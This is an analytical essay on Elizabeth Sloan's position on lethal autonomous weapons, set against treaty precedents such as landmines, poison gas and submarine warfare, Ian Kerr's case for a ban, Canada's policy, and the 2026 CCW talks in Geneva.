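Sloan is not known to have taken a side on a ban. In her chapter in Braun and colleagues, she neither endorses nor expressly rejects one. She mentions the idea once, when she describes the expert meetings in Geneva as the work of "groups seeking their ban", although states convened those meetings and the campaign groups attended. She proposes limits that the United States and its allies would set for themselves, rather than an international agreement to regulate the weapons, and warns that attitudes could change suddenly. "Robotics at War" shares wording with the chapter, so it probably doesn't take a very different position, but the overlap doesn't prove this.

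### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Sloan concludes that lethal autonomous robots would "occupy a unique moral ground". She reasons that with other weapons, the decision to fire can be traced back to a person. But autonomous weapons would not cause mass destruction, as nuclear weapons do, or the superfluous suffering that she thinks led states to ban chemical and biological weapons. She expects them to be precise and to do limited collateral damage. She therefore sees arguments for constraining them as "grounded more in ethical than physical concerns", and predicts that their acceptability will depend on the ethical climate. The volume's editors call this prediction "potentially contrarian".

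Sloan's comparison suggests that a ban would be hard to achieve. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) lists qualities of a weapon that have helped bans succeed, including that it causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or is ineffective. If Sloan is right about their effects, autonomous weapons do not cause unnecessary suffering and are not inherently indiscriminate. They would also be effective if, as she suggests, a force without them might be unable to compete.

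She leaves out a closer precedent, the anti-personnel landmine, which goes off when someone steps on it. Monckton, in the next chapter of the same book, counts mines among the earliest military robots. Most states have banned these mines under a treaty signed in Ottawa in 1997, largely because mines go on maiming civilians long after a war ends. That reason supports Sloan's view that physical effects persuade governments, but the treaty also shows that states can ban a weapon that fires without a human decision. Nuclear weapons are evidence against her view about physical effects, since theirs are the worst of all and no state that has them has accepted a ban.

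Sloan's claim about precision also fits badly with her legal argument that machines can't yet tell civilians from soldiers. A weapon can hit exactly what it aims at and still aim at the wrong person. As long as that is likely, the case for constraint rests on the risk to civilians as well as on moral doubt, so a change in the ethical climate would not remove it. Sloan's conclusion would hold only if engineers built machines that could tell civilians from soldiers.

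### Unrestricted submarine warfare

Sloan cites the American prohibition on unrestricted submarine warfare (sinking merchant ships without warning) as evidence that ethical restraint can collapse. The United States went to war with Germany in 1917 partly over this practice, but within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the US Navy ordered its submarines to use it against Japan.

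Sloan calls the prohibition "ethical", but it was also law. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which the United States had ratified, forbade submarines to sink merchant ships before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. The example therefore shows that written rules can fail as well as unwritten restraint, since this one failed on the first day of the war. The change was less sudden than Sloan implies. In *"Execute against Japan"* (2009), the naval historian Joel Ira Holwitt traces the order to planning by American officers in the months before the attack.

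The treaty in this example let navies keep their submarines and restricted only how they could use them, so the example does not show that a ban on a weapon would fail. Once war came, captains needed only a new order to abandon those rules. Sloan's limits would also let armed forces keep autonomous weapons and restrict when commanders could use them, so the example counts at least as much against her proposal as against a ban. A state that had never built such weapons would need longer to start using them, though perhaps not much longer if it could convert remote-controlled drones with new software.

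Restraint on poison gas lasted better in the same war. The United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of gas in war, until 1975, yet it did not use gas in battle against Germany or Japan. An enemy could have retaliated with gas, whereas submarines could cut off Japan's imports with losses the US Navy was willing to accept. A state's gain from breaking a rule seems to matter more than whether the rule is in writing. If Sloan is right about competition, autonomous weapons look more like submarines than gas, and restraint on them is less likely to last.

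Attitudes can also change without a shock like Pearl Harbor. In the 1990s, Sloan recalls, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff stressed that technology was meant "to equip the man". In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, still expected people to supervise every autonomous system at some level. A year later a Pentagon research programme foresaw systems that could make decisions and react without human interaction.

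### The open letter and Ian Kerr

In July 2015, two months after the Kingston conference, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. In *A ban on killer robots is the ethical choice*, an opinion piece for the *Ottawa Citizen*, Kerr (2015) counted more than 16,000 signatories. That figure includes people from related fields. In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, Sauer (2016) put the number of AI and robotics researchers at more than 3,000.

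Kerr thought the debate had focused on how soon the weapons would arrive, whether they could comply with the law, and whether a ban could work if some states ignored it. He agreed with Sloan about the law, writing that machines had no obvious way to meet its requirements. But he thought asking whether a ban would work missed the point. He wrote that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line", no matter which side does it. He quoted Charles Gonthier, a justice of the Supreme Court of Canada, who had argued in another context that new technology makes bans harder to enforce but is no reason to give up on them.

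Kerr and Sloan both rest the case for constraint mainly on ethics. Sloan holds that what people find acceptable changes with events, while Kerr holds that the principle stays the same whatever people come to accept. Both could be right, since she is predicting what governments will do and he is arguing about what they ought to do. Americans changed their policy on sinking merchant ships in 1941, but that doesn't show that leaving the crews to drown had become right. Still, a treaty has to survive the kind of pressure Sloan describes, and Kerr doesn't say what a government should do if its enemy breaks the ban.

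Kerr also makes the letter sound closer to his own view than it is. He says its signatories feared a military AI arms race and a public backlash against AI. A ban can prevent an arms race only if enough states obey it, so the letter's argument depends on a ban being effective, a consideration Kerr sets aside.

### How Sloan's limits differ from a treaty

Sloan recommends that armed forces use lethal machines without a human tether only where those machines are likely to meet nothing but other machines. She addresses this advice to the United States and its allies, which could drop the limits whenever they liked, whereas a treaty would bind its members to one another and normally require a government to give notice before leaving. Her limits also cover only deployment, so a government could follow them while developing and stockpiling autonomous weapons in case it changed its mind. Even the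 limits on deployment are softly worded, as much a forecast as a rule, since she writes that leaders "will want to" observe them.

Her limits are broader, though, than the ban in the open letter, because they cover semi-autonomous weapons and make no exception for defence. An automatic gun guarding a base against infantry would break Sloan's rule, but the letter's signatories might not have counted it as an offensive weapon.

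Leah West, a Carleton colleague of Sloan's and a former national-security lawyer for the Canadian government, sets a different limit. She told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that limited uses of automated weapons cause little controversy when only combatants are in range, or when the AI carries out targeting decisions that people have made. West is concerned about the risk to innocent people, so unlike Sloan she could accept an autonomous attack on a warship at sea.

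### The record after 2015

Sloan's last known public comment on robotic weapons is a March 2016 interview with CBC News. General Jonathan Vance, then chief of Canada's defence staff, had just announced that he wanted armed drones. "It's high time that Canada bought that kind of a drone," Sloan said, adding that arming them "simply provides options in a war zone". She also said that "a human is still in charge and directly tethered to that platform".

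All of this matches the chapter's support for remote-controlled weapons and adds nothing new about autonomous ones. Her remark about the tether suggests at most that her support depended on it, but she did not say she would oppose a drone without one.

A human can be in charge, in Sloan's sense, and still have little time to exercise judgment. Writing in Policy Options in 2025, Nishtha Gupta, a public policy student in British Columbia, described Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds approving each strike proposed by an AI system called Lavender, even though they knew that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong.

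Sloan has made no known statement on autonomous weapons or a ban since 2015, when she wrote the chapter published in 2018. Nothing suggests that she has changed her mind, but her silence is poor evidence that she hasn't, because she has worked mainly on other subjects and the use of drones in Ukraine has since given her good reason to reconsider.

### Canada's position

Canada's government has gone further than Sloan in its stated aims. Its 2017 defence policy promised only "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. The Ploughshares Monitor's *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy* (2020) reported that the foreign minister was instructed in his December 2019 mandate letter to work towards an international ban on developing or using fully autonomous weapons.

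Canadian opinion had been moving the same way. In OpenCanada's *Why ‘killer robots’ are neither feminist nor ethical* (2019), a campaigner for a ban reported a poll in which 60% of Canadians opposed autonomous weapons, up from 55% two years earlier, and only 15% supported them. Among opponents, 67% said one reason was that machines should not be allowed to kill. Sloan was right that the objection is largely ethical, but the ethical climate turned against the weapons over those two years. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for the poll. Respondents also answered in peacetime, so their answers don't show what they would think after an attack.

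*Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* calls Canada's approach "studied ambiguity". Canada has spoken in favour of a ban and taken part in the Geneva talks, but has avoided concrete support for negotiating binding rules and has not enacted meaningful limits at home. Gupta argues that the government can act without a treaty. She wants it to declare that Canada will not use AI-assisted weapons that select and attack human targets without a human decision. This would make something close to Sloan's rule a public commitment, which would be harder to drop quietly.

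### The UN talks

Most governments now say they want rules. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported the 2026 resolution. General Assembly resolutions like these are not binding. The CCW could produce a binding protocol, but it works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision.

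The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Secretary-General António Guterres asked the conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". This would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, so the choice between a ban and regulation is less stark than it was in 2015. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, a large majority of the membership favoured binding rules, according to the headline count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

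Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had put "negotiate" in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and neither was in the draft by 3:30 a.m.

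States agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, but did not settle whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not agree on a clear, immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

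More than eleven years after Sloan wrote her chapter, a government that wants limits on these weapons still has to set its own, as she proposed, or look for partners outside the CCW. Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW. Canada led such an effort in the 1990s with the landmine treaty, which the United States never joined. The United States and Russia would probably also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Canada would again have to decide whether to give up a weapon that its closest ally was keeping.
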